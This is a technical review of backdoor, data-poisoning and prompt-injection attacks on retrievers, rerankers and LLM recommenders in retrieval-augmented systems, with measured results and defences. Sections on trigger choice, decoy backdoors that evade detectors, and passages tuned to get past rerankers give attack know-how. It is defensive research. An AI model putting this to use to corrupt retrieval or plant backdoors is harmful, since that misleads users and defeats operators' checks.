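Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, followed the attack through to the code a language model writes. Their retriever is a CodeBERT dual encoder that the attacker trains and publishes. They chose trigger tokens that are common in vulnerable code but rare in clean code, such as "obos". During training, they put the trigger in place of the variable whose replacement changed the function's vector most, on the theory that a larger disruption teaches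 a stronger link. With "file" as the target, this method brought planted code into the top five for 50% of queries, compared with 16% when they replaced a variable similar to the trigger.

They planted ten vulnerable functions in a collection of about 22,000. Across three target words, at least one of the ten reached the top five for 37% to 51% of the targeted queries. The rate for BADCODE was 0.2% to 2.3% in the same test. The number of planted functions matters a great deal, since a single planted function reached the top five for only 12% of "file" queries.

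GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then wrote vulnerable code for 29% to 41% of the targeted queries, against 18% with no attack. Part of that increase probably has another cause, because the rate was 21% to 26% under BADCODE, even though its planted functions reached the ten results that GPT-4o read for at most 4% of queries. BADCODE is probably the fairer baseline. The vulnerability labels are also rough, because another language model assigned them. Checked against human reviewers, that model recognised 71% of the vulnerable programs and 77% of the safe ones.

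KillBadCode did not identify any of the new triggers. It removed 55% to 70% of the planted functions, but only because they contained other tokens that it wrongly flagged as suspicious.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, use rare coding habits as triggers, such as writing a "while" loop where most people would write a "for" loop. They note that a defender can destroy name-based triggers like BADCODE's by renaming every variable and function in the dataset, but their own triggers survive renaming. Renaming would also make a search engine less accurate, since names carry much of the meaning that queries match.

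Even clean models have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, searched unpoisoned models for tokens that raise code in the rankings when the query contains "file" or "data". Code with the tokens they found ranked, on average, between 24% and 32% of the way down the list. For the query "Read credentials from file", renaming "path" to "filename" moved a function with a hard-coded, password-like key from sixth place to second. An operator who scans a downloaded model for suspicious tokens will therefore find some even if nobody has tampered with the model.

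### A recommender that obeys the title

BadRec, the attack in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, puts the trigger only in the item. The attacker adds a string such as "5v" to the titles of a few products and creates fake users who choose them. The fake users' earlier choices are random or copied from real people, so nothing in their histories explains why they all chose a product marked "5v", and the recommender learns to rely on the title and ignore the history.

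The main target was LLaRA, a recommender built on a large language model. It receives the user's history and a pool of candidate items in one prompt and picks an item, so it is closer to a reranker than to a retriever, with the history in place of the query. With 1% of the training data poisoned, LLaRA chose a randomly marked item in 96% to 100% of tests on music, film and game data. In the tests where the mark was a short string of characters, a clean LLaRA chose the marked item at most 7% of the time. Poisoning did not make ordinary recommendations noticeably worse. The attack also worked on a second recommender, TALLRec, but there one of only 16 training examples was poisoned, or about 6%.

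The proposed defence, P-Scanner, is a language model that checks each title and removes items whose titles contain out-of-place text. A second language model generates triggers for P-Scanner's training and is itself trained to produce more of the kind that P-Scanner misses. Against the short character triggers, P-Scanner cut the attack's success rate on LLaRA to 0.1% or less. The share of correct first choices on clean data fell by 2 to 9 percentage points. The music and film percentages are consistent with test sets of only about 120 and 95 cases, so the size of that loss is uncertain. Rewriting every title also disabled most triggers but lowered the share of correct first choices by 11 to 22 points.

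P-Scanner suits product titles because they are short and an odd string stands out. Detecting "wb" in a variable name would be harder because the trigger looks like normal code.

### Triggers in the document and triggers shared with the query

A dual encoder is well suited to shared triggers. Suppose the third number in each query's vector shows whether the query contains "file", so an ordinary query is (2, 1, 0) and a "file" query is (2, 1, 1). A good function with vector (3, 0, 0) scores 6 for both queries, and a poor one with vector (1, 1, 0) scores 3 for both. If the trigger changes the poor function's vector to (1, 1, 4), it still scores 3 for the ordinary query but scores 7 for the "file" query, where it now ranks above the good function.

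A trigger that works for every query has to increase the function's vector at a position where nearly all query vectors are positive. If the trigger changed the poor function's vector to (3, 1, 0), the function would score 7 for both queries here, but queries on other subjects may have a small or zero value in the first position. A cross-encoder avoids this problem because it processes the query and function together, and can learn to react to the trigger alone or only when it appears with certain queries. Document-only triggers therefore probably suit rerankers better than retrievers, though none of these studies compares the two directly.

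The attacker's choice also depends on whom the attack should reach. The "cf" and "5v" triggers work for any query or user, as long as the marked item is among the candidates. BADCODE's "wb" works only for queries containing "file", about 6% of all queries. Almost nobody sets off an attack that depends on a rare keyword like "pyx2obj" unless the attacker can get the word into their queries. In agentic search, where a language model writes the queries, a common target word can appear without any person typing it.

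A trigger is harder to find if it works only for queries containing a target word. When a trigger depends only on the document, a marked passage about tax refunds can come first for a question about fleas, which is obviously wrong. Marked code that rises only for "file" may well have something to do with files, so its high rank looks reasonable. Systematic testing also requires more tests. Trying 30,000 possible tokens with a single query takes 30,000 tests, but trying each with 20 possible target words takes 600,000, and a rare target word might not be among the 20.

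## A compromised reranker compared with a compromised retriever

Every attack described so far raises the rank of an item that carries the attacker's mark, so someone has to get the mark into the collection. A backdoored retriever can work without marked items. *Backdoor in the Loop* tests an attacker who supplies only the retriever and cannot add, edit or delete documents. The operator downloads the model, runs it over a trustworthy collection and gets normal results until a question contains the trigger.

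### A backdoored retriever over clean documents

The system under attack uses agentic search. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes a query, reads the results, and then either answers or searches again. Each search combines the user's original question with the new query, so a trigger in the question reaches the retriever in every round. There is no reranker, so the language model reads the retriever's top three passages directly.

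The researchers attacked two dual encoders, E5 and Contriever, which searched Wikipedia. They trained each on 27,500 ordinary examples and 2,752 poisoned ones, a poisoning rate of 9.1%. In each poisoned example, they put a trigger in the question and taught the retriever to favour a passage that the original model had scored near the bottom. They trained separate models for each of three triggers: the words "author" and "how", and the symbol "##".

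They then asked 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, which usually require facts from several pages, and 1,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA. They scored the answers by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer. On questions without the trigger, the change in F1 ranged between a loss of 1.52 points and a gain of 1.92. Adding the trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. With E5 and the trigger "how", for example, the HotpotQA score fell from 55.9 to 25.0.

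For these tests, the researchers don't report how the original retriever handles a stray "author" or "##" in the question, so the extra word itself may account for a little of the drop. A smaller test avoids this problem by using questions that already contain "author", such as "Who is the author of ...?", apparently 90 from each dataset. On these, F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the backdoored retrievers than with the originals. Ninety questions give only a rough estimate of the drop, but it is too large to be chance.

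Only 0.8% of TriviaQA questions contain "author", so a loss of about 16 points on them lowers the overall average by about 0.13 points. No operator would notice that in a routine test, but the affected users would get noticeably worse answers.

In the targeted attack, the researchers trained the retriever to return Wikipedia's passage on Pavia Cathedral whenever the question contained "author". The passage was among the three results in every round for at least 99.8% of triggered questions, and F1 fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points. When asked about the helicopter that carries the US president, the system answered "Leonardo da Vinci", who is mentioned in the cathedral passage.

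This version is easier to notice. The original retrievers never returned the passage about the Italian cathedral in these tests, but the backdoored ones returned it for 1.8% to 2.7% of questions without the trigger, perhaps because the language model sometimes wrote "author" into its own queries. An operator who counted how often each document was retrieved would probably question why this one came up so often.

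Another version, the round-control attack, wastes the operator's time and money by prolonging searches. The attacker trains a separate model on past searches to predict which passages lead the language model to stop searching, then trains the retriever to return passages that keep the search going. At the strongest setting, triggered questions took 78% to 88% more rounds and 80% to 126% more time, and F1 fell by 24 to 29 points. Only part of this seems to need the special training. The cathedral attack, which wasn't designed to prolong searches, already increased the number of rounds by 35% to 59%, because a language model that gets useless passages tends to keep searching.

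### How far each stage can reach

No experiment has tested the same attack on both a retriever and a reranker using the same collection. This comparison therefore rests partly on how the two kinds of model work and partly on measurements of one or the other.

A backdoored retriever can return any passage in the collection, as the cathedral test shows. A backdoored reranker behind a clean retriever could not have produced that result, because a passage about a cathedral would almost never be among the top 100 candidates for a question about a helicopter.

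Take a hypothetical case. An attacker's marked passage enters the top 100 for 30% of queries, and a backdoored reranker then puts it first 96.9% of the time, the rate in the test by Tong and colleagues. The passage ranks first for

0.30 × 0.969 ≈ 29% of queries

A perfect backdoor would raise the attack's success rate only to 30%. The attacker therefore has much more to gain from getting the passage into more candidate sets than from improving the trigger. One way is to write a passage that suits many popular questions. The operator may also help accidentally by raising k, the number of candidates passed to the reranker, from 100 to 200.

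Agentic search also helps the attacker, since each round produces a new candidate set. If the passage had an independent 29% chance of ranking first in each of three rounds, it would rank first at least once for about 64% of questions (1 − 0.71³). The real figure would be lower because searches for the same question resemble one another.

### Keeping true evidence out

A backdoor in either stage can keep true evidence from the language model, but a reranker can do it with a smaller change in rank. If the retriever passes on k = 100 passages and the reranker keeps m = 5, a backdoored retriever has to push a useful passage below 100th place to stop the reranker from recovering it, while a backdoored reranker only has to push it from the top five to sixth. Without a reranker, a backdoored retriever can exclude a passage with a much smaller demotion, and in *Backdoor in the Loop* fourth place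 was low enough.

The measurements all come from retrievers. In *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, the researchers chose 100 questions from each of three datasets and planted five passages with a false answer for each question. They then edited about 1.6% of a public retriever's weights so that it would favour the planted passages. These are the results on MS MARCO, with answers from Mistral 7B:

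| Stage of the attack | True passages in the top five | Planted passages in the top five | Correct answers | Attacker's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.35 | 0 | 71% | 3% |
| Passages planted | 0.30 | 1.87 | 40% | 47% |
| Retriever edited as well | 0.04 | 4.84 | 1% | 93% |

The edited retriever suppresses the truth mainly by giving planted passages nearly all five places. The edit isn't always necessary. On HotpotQA, planting the passages alone cut correct answers from 52% to 1%, because the unedited retriever already ranked those passages highly.

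A backdoored reranker could crowd out evidence in the same way if the candidate set contained five marked passages. A single marked passage is not enough, because moving it to first place pushes the others down by one at most, and the language model loses only the passage that was fifth.

A reranker could also learn to score good passages low whenever the query contains a trigger, and the attacker wouldn't need to plant a passage. The damage might be milder than with a retriever, because even the worst of 100 candidates usually has something to do with the question. Nobody seems to have tested either kind of suppression on a reranker.

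### What can set off the attack

A cross-encoder can react to a particular query and passage together but ignore either one on its own. The best evidence is a small test in *DisarmRAG*, which edited a cross-encoder for each of 50 questions to favour one planted text. The average score of the targeted pairs rose from 0.000 to 0.999, while the scores of other pairs changed by less than 0.005 on average. *DisarmRAG* didn't test how these edits would affect a full ranking or a language model's answers.

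A dual encoder can raise a passage's score for a query only by moving the query's vector, the passage's vector or both, and any such move also changes other scores. Because the scores are dot products, a passage that beats a rival for two queries also beats it for every query whose vector lies on the line between them. For example, if the attacker's passage wins by 6 to 5 for one query and by 4 to 3 for another, it wins by 5 to 4 for a query halfway between them, because each passage's score there is the average of its other two.

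The attacker could train the retriever to move the middle query, but that would also change the query's scores with every other passage. A cross-encoder doesn't have this limit, and could favour the passage for the two outer queries but not for the middle one.

Attackers have tried moving the query vector, the passage vector, and both. *Your RAG is Unfair* describes a backdoor in the query encoder. *DisarmRAG* mainly moves the passage vector, because its training penalises any change to the vector of the targeted question. Without that penalty, the retriever lost at least two-thirds of its recall (the share of relevant passages it finds in its top 100) on ordinary questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. With the penalty, it lost only about one percentage point.

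In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a retriever so that grammatical errors move both the question's vector and the passage's vector. They put errors into some training questions and into the correct passages for those questions, which taught the retriever to match errors with errors. A question such as "How tall is the actors who plays Hagrid during Harry Potter?" can then bring up a planted skirt advertisement that also contains errors. The planted passages made up only 0.048% of the collection, but in a collection of 21 million passages, an attacker would have to plant about 10,000.

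A dual encoder's lack of precision can help the attacker. In *DisarmRAG*, the edited retriever still returned the planted text more than 99% of the time when a language model reworded the targeted questions. A backdoor in a cross-encoder could be narrower, which would make it harder for a tester to find, but a user who worded the question differently might not trigger it.

### Finding and replacing the bad model

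An operator who discovers a backdoored retriever has to encode the whole collection again, because the stored passage vectors came from the bad model and another model's query vectors won't match them. *Backdoor in the Loop* re-encoded the collection for every version of the retriever that it tried to repair. At 40 passages a second, roughly the speed that Chauhan and Agarwal measured for a small dual encoder on a workstation, 21 million passages would take about six days. But if the query encoder is a separate model, only that encoder is corrupt, and a clean copy exists, the operator can restore it and keep the stored vectors.

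Replacing a reranker is much simpler than replacing a retriever. A cross-encoder stores no passage vectors, so a new one takes effect with the next query. A reranker is also easier to check, because an operator can give the same candidates to a second reranker and compare the two orders. The same check on a retriever requires a second set of passage vectors.

Further training on clean data, an alternative to replacement, has not worked on retrievers. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, after up to 30 passes over 27,500 clean examples, the best F1 on triggered HotpotQA questions was 25.5, compared with 25.6 before the repair. The edited retriever in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* kept 82% to 94% of the attack's effect after similar training. But clean training removed most of the backdoor's effect on Tong and colleagues' marking judge. These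 mixed results make it hard to predict what clean training would do for a reranker, and nobody seems to have tried it.

The attacker can also make a backdoored retriever harder to detect. *Backdoor in the Loop* added a decoy backdoor with a different trigger, then briefly trained the model to forget it. This disturbed the patterns that detectors look for but left the original backdoor working. The spectral signatures detector, which looks for questions with unusual vectors, was scored on how well it told "author" questions from others, where 0 is guessing and 50 is perfect separation. Its score fell from 46.5 before the decoy to 29.3 afterwards, so the concealment was only partial. The test set contained just 30 "author" questions. The detector also flags suspicious questions, so an operator would still have to work out that the model was to blame.

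### A backdoored retriever with a clean reranker

In the reverse case, a backdoored retriever can put the attacker's passage into nearly every candidate set, but a clean reranker then scores it by its content. The clean reranker in the test by Tong and colleagues ranked the attacker's passage first for only 0.687% of queries. Combining that figure with the hypothetical case above gives a rough picture of how often the passage would rank first:

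| | Clean reranker | Backdoored reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Clean retriever (passage in the top 100 for 30% of queries) | 0.2% | 29% |
| Backdoored retriever (passage in the top 100 for every query) | 0.7% | 96.9% |

On these numbers, a backdoored retriever achieves little against a clean reranker if the passage is unrelated to the question, which is the assumption behind the clean-reranker column. A passage that seems to answer the question is much harder to filter out. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), where the retriever had no backdoor, a clean cross-encoder only reduced the rate at which planted passages reached the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%.

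The retriever attack in *DisarmRAG* relies on a planted instruction that tells the language model to trust the retrieved texts without checking them. The edited retriever ranks this instruction highly, but a clean reranker would probably discard it before the language model could read it. In a 50-question test, the cross-encoder gave the instruction an average score of 0.000 before the researchers tampered with the cross-encoder.

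A clean reranker would be more likely to keep the false passages planted alongside the instruction, because each begins with the targeted question. With the instruction, the attack misled GPT-4o mini on 94% of items from Natural Questions. Comparable attacks that planted only false passages succeeded on 39% to 48%, so a clean reranker might roughly halve the attack's success. The researchers agree that a trusted reranker may help, but they did not test one in the full pipeline.

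A clean reranker also can't recover evidence that the retriever has left out. If the operator of the system in *Backdoor in the Loop* fetched 100 candidates instead of three and added a clean reranker, the reranker would probably drop the cathedral passage, and the other 99 might well include the answer. The untargeted attack is more worrying because it teaches the retriever to prefer irrelevant passages in general, so it could fill all 100 places with them. The study does not report how far the true evidence fell in the ranking, so we can't tell whether it would still be among the 100.

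A larger candidate set makes a backdoored retriever less likely to exclude true evidence, but it also gives a backdoored reranker more passages to promote. The safer size depends on which model the operator has more reason to trust.

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have planted the same backdoor in both a retriever and a reranker. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) lists the collection, the retriever and the language model as targets, and covers reranking only as a defence. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) describes passages written to get past both stages, but that attack leaves both models unmodified. *DisarmRAG* comes closest because it edits both kinds of model, but it does so in separate tests.

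The 96.9% in the table is therefore only a calculation, and it assumes that one passage can contain the triggers for both models. That seems feasible for an attacker who supplies both models and so chooses both triggers. An operator can make this less likely by getting the retriever and the reranker from unrelated suppliers.

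## How reranking changes which planted passages a language model reads

An attacker who can't tamper with any model can still add text to the collection. The planted passage must then rank well on its content alone, first with the retriever and then with the reranker. Many attacks tune their text only to the retriever, and several studies from 2026 measured the effect of adding a reranker. In one, chunking and reranking together defeated most earlier attacks. In another, reranking kept only about one in seven planted passages out of the top ten. Rerankers built on large language models sometimes promoted the attacker's text.

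### Why text that fools the retriever can fail at the reranker

Search systems usually split long documents into short chunks before computing vectors. Suppose an attacker plants a page claiming that fleas live for ten years. The opening asks in several ways how long fleas live, the middle describes a pet shop, and the last line says "they survive for ten years". The vector for the whole page may lie close to the vector for a question about how long fleas live. After the split, the first chunk is on topic but has no answer, and the last chunk gives the false answer without mentioning fleas.

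*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* measures this loss with a ratio:

signal retention = retriever score of the best chunk / retriever score of the whole document

If the whole page scores 0.80 and its best chunk scores 0.24, the page has kept 0.3 of its signal. The researchers cut planted documents into chunks of 128 characters, or about 20 English words. Documents from three earlier attacks kept a median of 0.30 to 0.34, and those from the researchers' own attack kept 0.807. With chunks of 512 characters, about 85 words, the earlier attacks kept roughly 0.7. The loss of signal therefore depends heavily on the chunk size, and 20 words is very short compared with MS MARCO passages, which average 56 words.

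The reported median of 0.319 for PoisonedRAG, one of the three earlier attacks, is hard to explain. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) confirmed from PoisonedRAG's published code that the attack puts the target question in front of every planted passage. The first chunk should therefore contain the question almost word for word and match it about as well as the whole document does. The published data files leave the question out, so the test may have used passages without it.

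A chunk that the retriever returns must also score well with the cross-encoder. A chunk that merely repeats the query's words can score well with a dual encoder, but a cross-encoder can learn to score it low, because its training data usually include irrelevant passages that share many words with the query.

This protection has gaps. Tamber and colleagues list copying the query into an irrelevant passage as one attack that can fool both retrievers and rerankers. Rerankers also don't check facts, so a passage that clearly but wrongly says fleas live for ten years may well rank above a true passage that takes three sentences to reach the point.

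### What happened to earlier attacks

With only a retriever, the three earlier attacks tested in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* produced the attacker's answer 84% to 96% of the time. Adding chunking and a reranker lowered the rate to between 12% and 37%, across three question sets and six language models. Because both steps were added at once, the reranker's share of the drop isn't clear.

The researchers' own attack succeeded 89% to 96% of the time in the full system. It writes text in which each chunk makes sense alone, and tunes that text to both stages. The attacker doesn't need the victim's models, only open models of a similar design. To see which parts of the method matter, the researchers removed them one at a time and tested the result on Natural Questions with GPT-4o:

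| Version of the attack | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Complete | 92.2% |
| Without tuning for shifted chunk boundaries | 61.3% |
| Without tuning to the reranker | 55.8% |
| Without keeping each chunk close to the question | 43.4% |
| Tuned to the retriever alone | 14.2% |

The paper describes reranker tuning as the most important part of the attack, but its table shows that success drops more without the part that keeps each chunk close to the question. More strangely, when the researchers gave reranker tuning a quarter of its usual weight, success fell to 45.3%, which is lower than with no reranker tuning at all. The reported variation between runs, under 1.2 points, is too small to explain that. The large gap between 92.2% and 14.2% is probably real, but the figures in between are less reliable.

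Shorter chunks weakened this attack too. With 128-character chunks, the attack succeeded 80% to 86% of the time when the system computed each chunk's vector separately. It succeeded 70% to 77% of the time with late chunking, in which the system reads the whole document first and splits the result afterwards. Late chunking makes each chunk's vector reflect the rest of the document, which dilutes what the attacker put into that chunk.

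### From a place in the top five to a wrong answer

In *SilentRetrieval*, the attacker instead starts from the genuine passage that ranks first for a question, changes some of its words, and adds a sentence with the false answer. The word changes keep the passage fluent and help it stay near the top despite the added sentence. Each question gets one planted passage of roughly 100 tokens, already about the size of a chunk.

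The test used 3,452 questions and 361,000 passages. A dual encoder retrieved the passages, and Llama-2-7B, a small and now old language model, read the top five. GPT-4 judged whether the answer endorsed the false claim. "Hybrid" in the table means that the retriever also used BM25 keyword matching:

| System | Planted passage in top ten | In top five | Wrong answers | Wrong answers / top-five hits |
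|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual encoder only | 84.6% | 76.8% | 57.5% | 0.75 |
| Hybrid | 79.2% | 68.1% | 52.3% | 0.77 |
| Dual encoder and reranker | 73.2% | 62.4% | 46.8% | 0.75 |
| Hybrid and reranker | 67.3% | 54.7% | 41.5% | 0.76 |

The last column, calculated from the other figures, hardly changes. The language model gave the attacker's answer about three times for every four times the planted passage reached the top five. In this test, reranking therefore prevented wrong answers by keeping the planted passage away from the language model. It didn't make the passages that still reached the model noticeably less effective, although better evidence beside them might have.

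The ratio of wrong answers to top-ten hits varies between systems. In a collection of 21 million passages, planted passages still reached the dual encoder's top ten for 74.2% of questions, but wrong answers fell to 41.5%. The ratio was therefore 0.56, compared with 0.68 in the smaller collection. The paper suggests that genuine passages compete more strongly in a large collection. The language model's own knowledge also matters, since about 18% of the attack's failures involved well-established facts, such as the speed of light, where the model ignored the false passage.

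The reranker's size made a modest difference. The reranker in the table has 22 million parameters. One with 33 million reduced top-ten hits to 68.9%, and monoT5, with 220 million, reduced them to 68.4% but took almost three times as long as the smallest.

An attacker who knows the reranker can tune the passage to it. Against the smallest reranker, this raised top-ten hits from 73.2% to 79.4%, recovering just over half of the drop caused by reranking. Each passage took 42 minutes to produce instead of 15. Nobody tried this against the two larger rerankers.

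### Why the estimates differ

The two studies disagree mostly because they planted different text. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* applied chunking and reranking to earlier attacks that had been written without regard to either. *SilentRetrieval* built each planted passage from the best genuine match for the question and did not split it into chunks afterwards. A cross-encoder is likely to rank such a passage highly because most of it is relevant.

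The two studies also started from different success rates. PoisonedRAG succeeded 86% to 93% of the time on Natural Questions in the first study before chunking and reranking, but only 48.2% of the time in the second, so its success rate had much more room to fall in the first. The second study planted one passage per question and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 judged that the answer endorsed the false claim. PoisonedRAG's original test planted five passages and counted any answer containing the false text as a success.

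*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, supports both findings. Reranking strongly weakened earlier attacks, but a new attack got past it by making small changes to convincing false documents, sometimes planting only one in the collection. Reranking therefore seems good at filtering out text tuned only to the retriever but poor at filtering out text that answers the question well. Since attackers can adapt, an operator should expect protection closer to the lower estimate.

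Giving the language model fewer passages also keeps out some planted ones. In *SilentRetrieval*, the reranker put the planted passage in its top ten for 73.2% of questions but in its top five for only 62.4%. However, a cutoff of five can also exclude genuine evidence that ranks sixth or seventh.

### Instructions aimed at language-model rerankers

A reranker built on a large language model may follow an instruction written into a candidate passage. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* tested two kinds of instruction. One tells the model to choose the passage, and the other redefines relevance so that the passage fits. The models compared two passages, chose the best of four, or put four in order.

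The results depended strongly on the model's design. Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning that they process text from left to right. An encoder-decoder model first reads the whole input in both directions and then writes its output with a separate part. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each word. The ranking scores below are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most credit for relevant results near the top:

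| Model | Design | Average attack success | Ranking score, clean | Ranking score, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, 3B | Encoder-decoder | 3.3% | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Decoder-only | 43.5% | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Decoder-only | 34.8% | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | Decoder-only | 83.6% | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 84.8% | 0.74 | 0.15 |

Under attack, every model except Flan-T5 ranked passages worse than BM25 keyword matching alone, which scored 0.51. Larger models were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they follow instructions better. Instructions at the end of a passage usually did more damage than those at the start.

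Flan-T5 resisted the attacks with little loss in quality, since its clean score was close to those of much larger models. The researchers suggest that reading in both directions makes it less likely to give undue weight to the end of its input. But they tested only two sizes of one encoder-decoder family, so the cause could also be Flan-T5's training. It couldn't produce a valid ordering of four passages even without an attack, which suggests that it follows unfamiliar instructions less well. Its average excludes those tests. The encoder-decoder design also doesn't protect every model, because Parry and colleagues used the word "true" to influence monoT5, a reranker with the same design.

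The ranking scores exaggerate what one attacker could do, because the researchers put an instruction into every irrelevant passage among the 100 candidates, which they call unlikely in practice. They also didn't test models that score one passage at a time. An ordinary BERT cross-encoder, which hasn't learned to follow instructions, would probably treat a planted instruction as off-topic text.

In a later study, the same team added the retriever and the final answer. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, edited product listings from an Amazon dataset so that a shopping assistant would recommend them. The retriever passed on ten listings, a language model reordered them and kept five, and the same model (Qwen3-8B) recommended three. Each edited product had originally ranked tenth out of ten. These are averages over two retrievers:

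| Text added to the listing | Reaches the reranker | Reaches the top five | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed instruction | 59% | 21% | 15% |
| Persuasive text that a language model wrote and refined | 92% | 57% | 47% |
| Word strings found by automated search | 75% | 4% | 1% |

The listing with the fixed instruction reached the top five in 69% of tests when the researchers gave it directly to the reranker, compared with 21% when it had to get past the retriever first. The instruction has nothing to do with the shopper's query, so it makes the listing a poorer match. One kind of persuasive text did better with the retriever in place because it repeated the query several times.

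Reranking all ten listings before showing them to the assistant raised the attacks' average success by 16.5 percentage points compared with the original order, because the reranker moved edited listings upwards. A cross-encoder usually has the opposite effect. Keeping only the top five reranked listings then lowered average success by 4.6 points. An operator who adds this kind of reranker as a defence could therefore help attackers. These results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, and stronger models might behave differently.

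### Detecting planted passages from inside the reranker

A cross-encoder builds a vector that represents the query and passage together, then reduces that vector to one score. The score holds less information than the vector, so two passages can both score 0.95 and still have quite different vectors.

Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026), in *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, use these vectors to look for planted passages. According to the project's code page, *CEG RAG*, their system, Cross-Encoder Guardian RAG (CEG-RAG), takes one vector for each query-passage pair from the reranker's final layer and treats the retrieved passages as a "bag".

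The detector uses multiple-instance learning, in which training labels can describe whole bags instead of single items. A bag counts as poisoned if at least one passage in it is. The detector can learn from many labelled bags which kinds of vector occur only in poisoned ones. In a simplified example, it gives five passages suspicion scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The highest score marks the bag as poisoned and the third passage as the likely cause. CEG-RAG then replaces the suspicious passages with others, so the language model still receives the same amount of text.

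On questions from MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, CEG-RAG detected more than 85% of poisoned bags and more than 88.4% of the planted passages, with very few false alarms. It reduced the attack's success rate by 88.74% on average. If that is a relative reduction, an attack that worked 90% of the time would still work about 10% of the time. CEG-RAG probably adds little computation, because the reranker has to run anyway.

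These are good results, but high detection rates often depend on how researchers build the planted passages. Kumar and Sahaym examined 21 published tests of defences, not including CEG-RAG's. In at least eight, the planted passages contained the target question word for word. In another five, the passages had a different giveaway, such as unusual length or repeated text. A detector can score well on such tests by detecting the giveaway rather than the false content.

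Deleting the copied question from PoisonedRAG's passages raised the share that a rebuilt version of the RAGuard filter missed from 19.1% to 76.3%. The retriever still returned 93% of the edited passages for their target questions. Cross-encoder vectors could be especially sensitive to the copied question, since the model reads the question and its copy together. Testing CEG-RAG on fluent passages without the question, like those in *SilentRetrieval*, would show how much it relies on such clues.

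False alarms also matter, but 12 of the 21 tests didn't report how often the defence, as deployed, raised them. Suppose attackers target one question in 1,000, and a detector catches 85% of poisoned bags but also flags 1% of clean ones. It would raise about 12 false alarms for each poisoned bag it caught. This may be tolerable for a system like CEG-RAG, because a false alarm only replaces some good passages with slightly worse ones.

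Detectors for planted instructions face the same problem. Yin and colleagues trained a small model on edited listings for 104 queries, and it found most of the edited listings for new queries. But when only one listing in ten was edited, about 29% of the listings it flagged were clean. The researchers apparently trained and tested it on the same seven attacks, so a new attack might get past it.

Operators can also make the reranker harder to manipulate. Tamber and colleagues train it on altered passages and penalise it whenever an alteration raises a passage's score. For irrelevant passages with the query copied in, the penalty applies if the passage scores above the relevant one. Training against one kind of alteration often failed to protect against others, but training against a combination gave broader protection and also improved ordinary ranking.

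### Why these defences need an honest reranker

Ordinary reranking, CEG-RAG and adversarial training all rely on the reranker's own calculations. If someone has trained the reranker to favour passages that contain a trigger, as in the "cf" experiment, its scores no longer filter those passages out.

CEG-RAG doesn't rely on the score alone, but the vectors it examines come from the same model. In a typical cross-encoder, the raw score is

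z = w · h

where h is the final vector for the query and passage and w is a set of fixed weights. Suppose that h has two numbers, the first for relevance and the second for signs of manipulation, and that w is (1, 0). An honest reranker might give an ordinary planted passage the vector (3, 2). Its raw score is 3, and a detector can notice the 2.

An attacker who trains the reranker could teach it to assign the vector (7, 0) to any passage containing the trigger. The raw score would rise to 7 and the sign of manipulation would disappear. The attacker only needs to make the vectors of triggered passages resemble those of relevant ones, which doesn't require knowing how the detector works. The operator's training examples wouldn't help, because they would include ordinary planted passages but none with the secret trigger.

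Nobody seems to have tested CEG-RAG on a backdoored reranker. It might catch a careless attacker, since a backdoor can leave unusual patterns in a model's vectors. But the operator would be relying on vectors from the same model that may be backdoored. Further training on altered passages isn't guaranteed to work either, because those passages are unlikely to contain the trigger.

Checks that use a separate model don't have this weakness. An operator can run one on the candidates before reranking, though it will miss a trigger that looks like normal text. The operator can also have the language model answer from each passage separately and take the most common answer. In *SilentRetrieval*, this reduced wrong answers from 57.5% to 38.2% with five passages and no reranker. Combined with hybrid retrieval and a clean reranker, it reduced them to 25.6%, but the system took six times as long to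 answer.

Voting among the five passages could limit the damage from a backdoored reranker that promotes one marked passage, because the other four can outvote it. If the attacker had planted three marked passages with the same false answer and the retriever had passed on all three, the reranker could give them a majority of the five places, and voting would fail.

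## Altering clicks to mislead a ranker that learns as it runs

A ranker that keeps learning from clicks can be misled while it is in use, without a backdoor. Two papers from 2023 were the first to study such attacks on ranked lists. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the attacker erases clicks on rival items. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023), the attacker either changes the list that users see or controls the clicks for a short time. Both papers prove that an attacker can promote a poor item by interfering in only a small share of rounds. Both also assume that the attacker can alter real users' feedback, which most real attackers can't do.

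### What counts as success

Suppose a pet shop sells L = 10 flea products and its web page has room for K = 5. In each of T rounds, a customer opens the page and the ranker picks and orders five products, then updates its estimates from the customer's clicks.

These rankers only estimate how often people click each product on this page, and they don't use product descriptions. A million rounds therefore means a million visits to the same page, or a million searches for the same query, and only popular queries get that many. In a two-stage search system, the L items would be the candidates that the retriever passes to the ranker.

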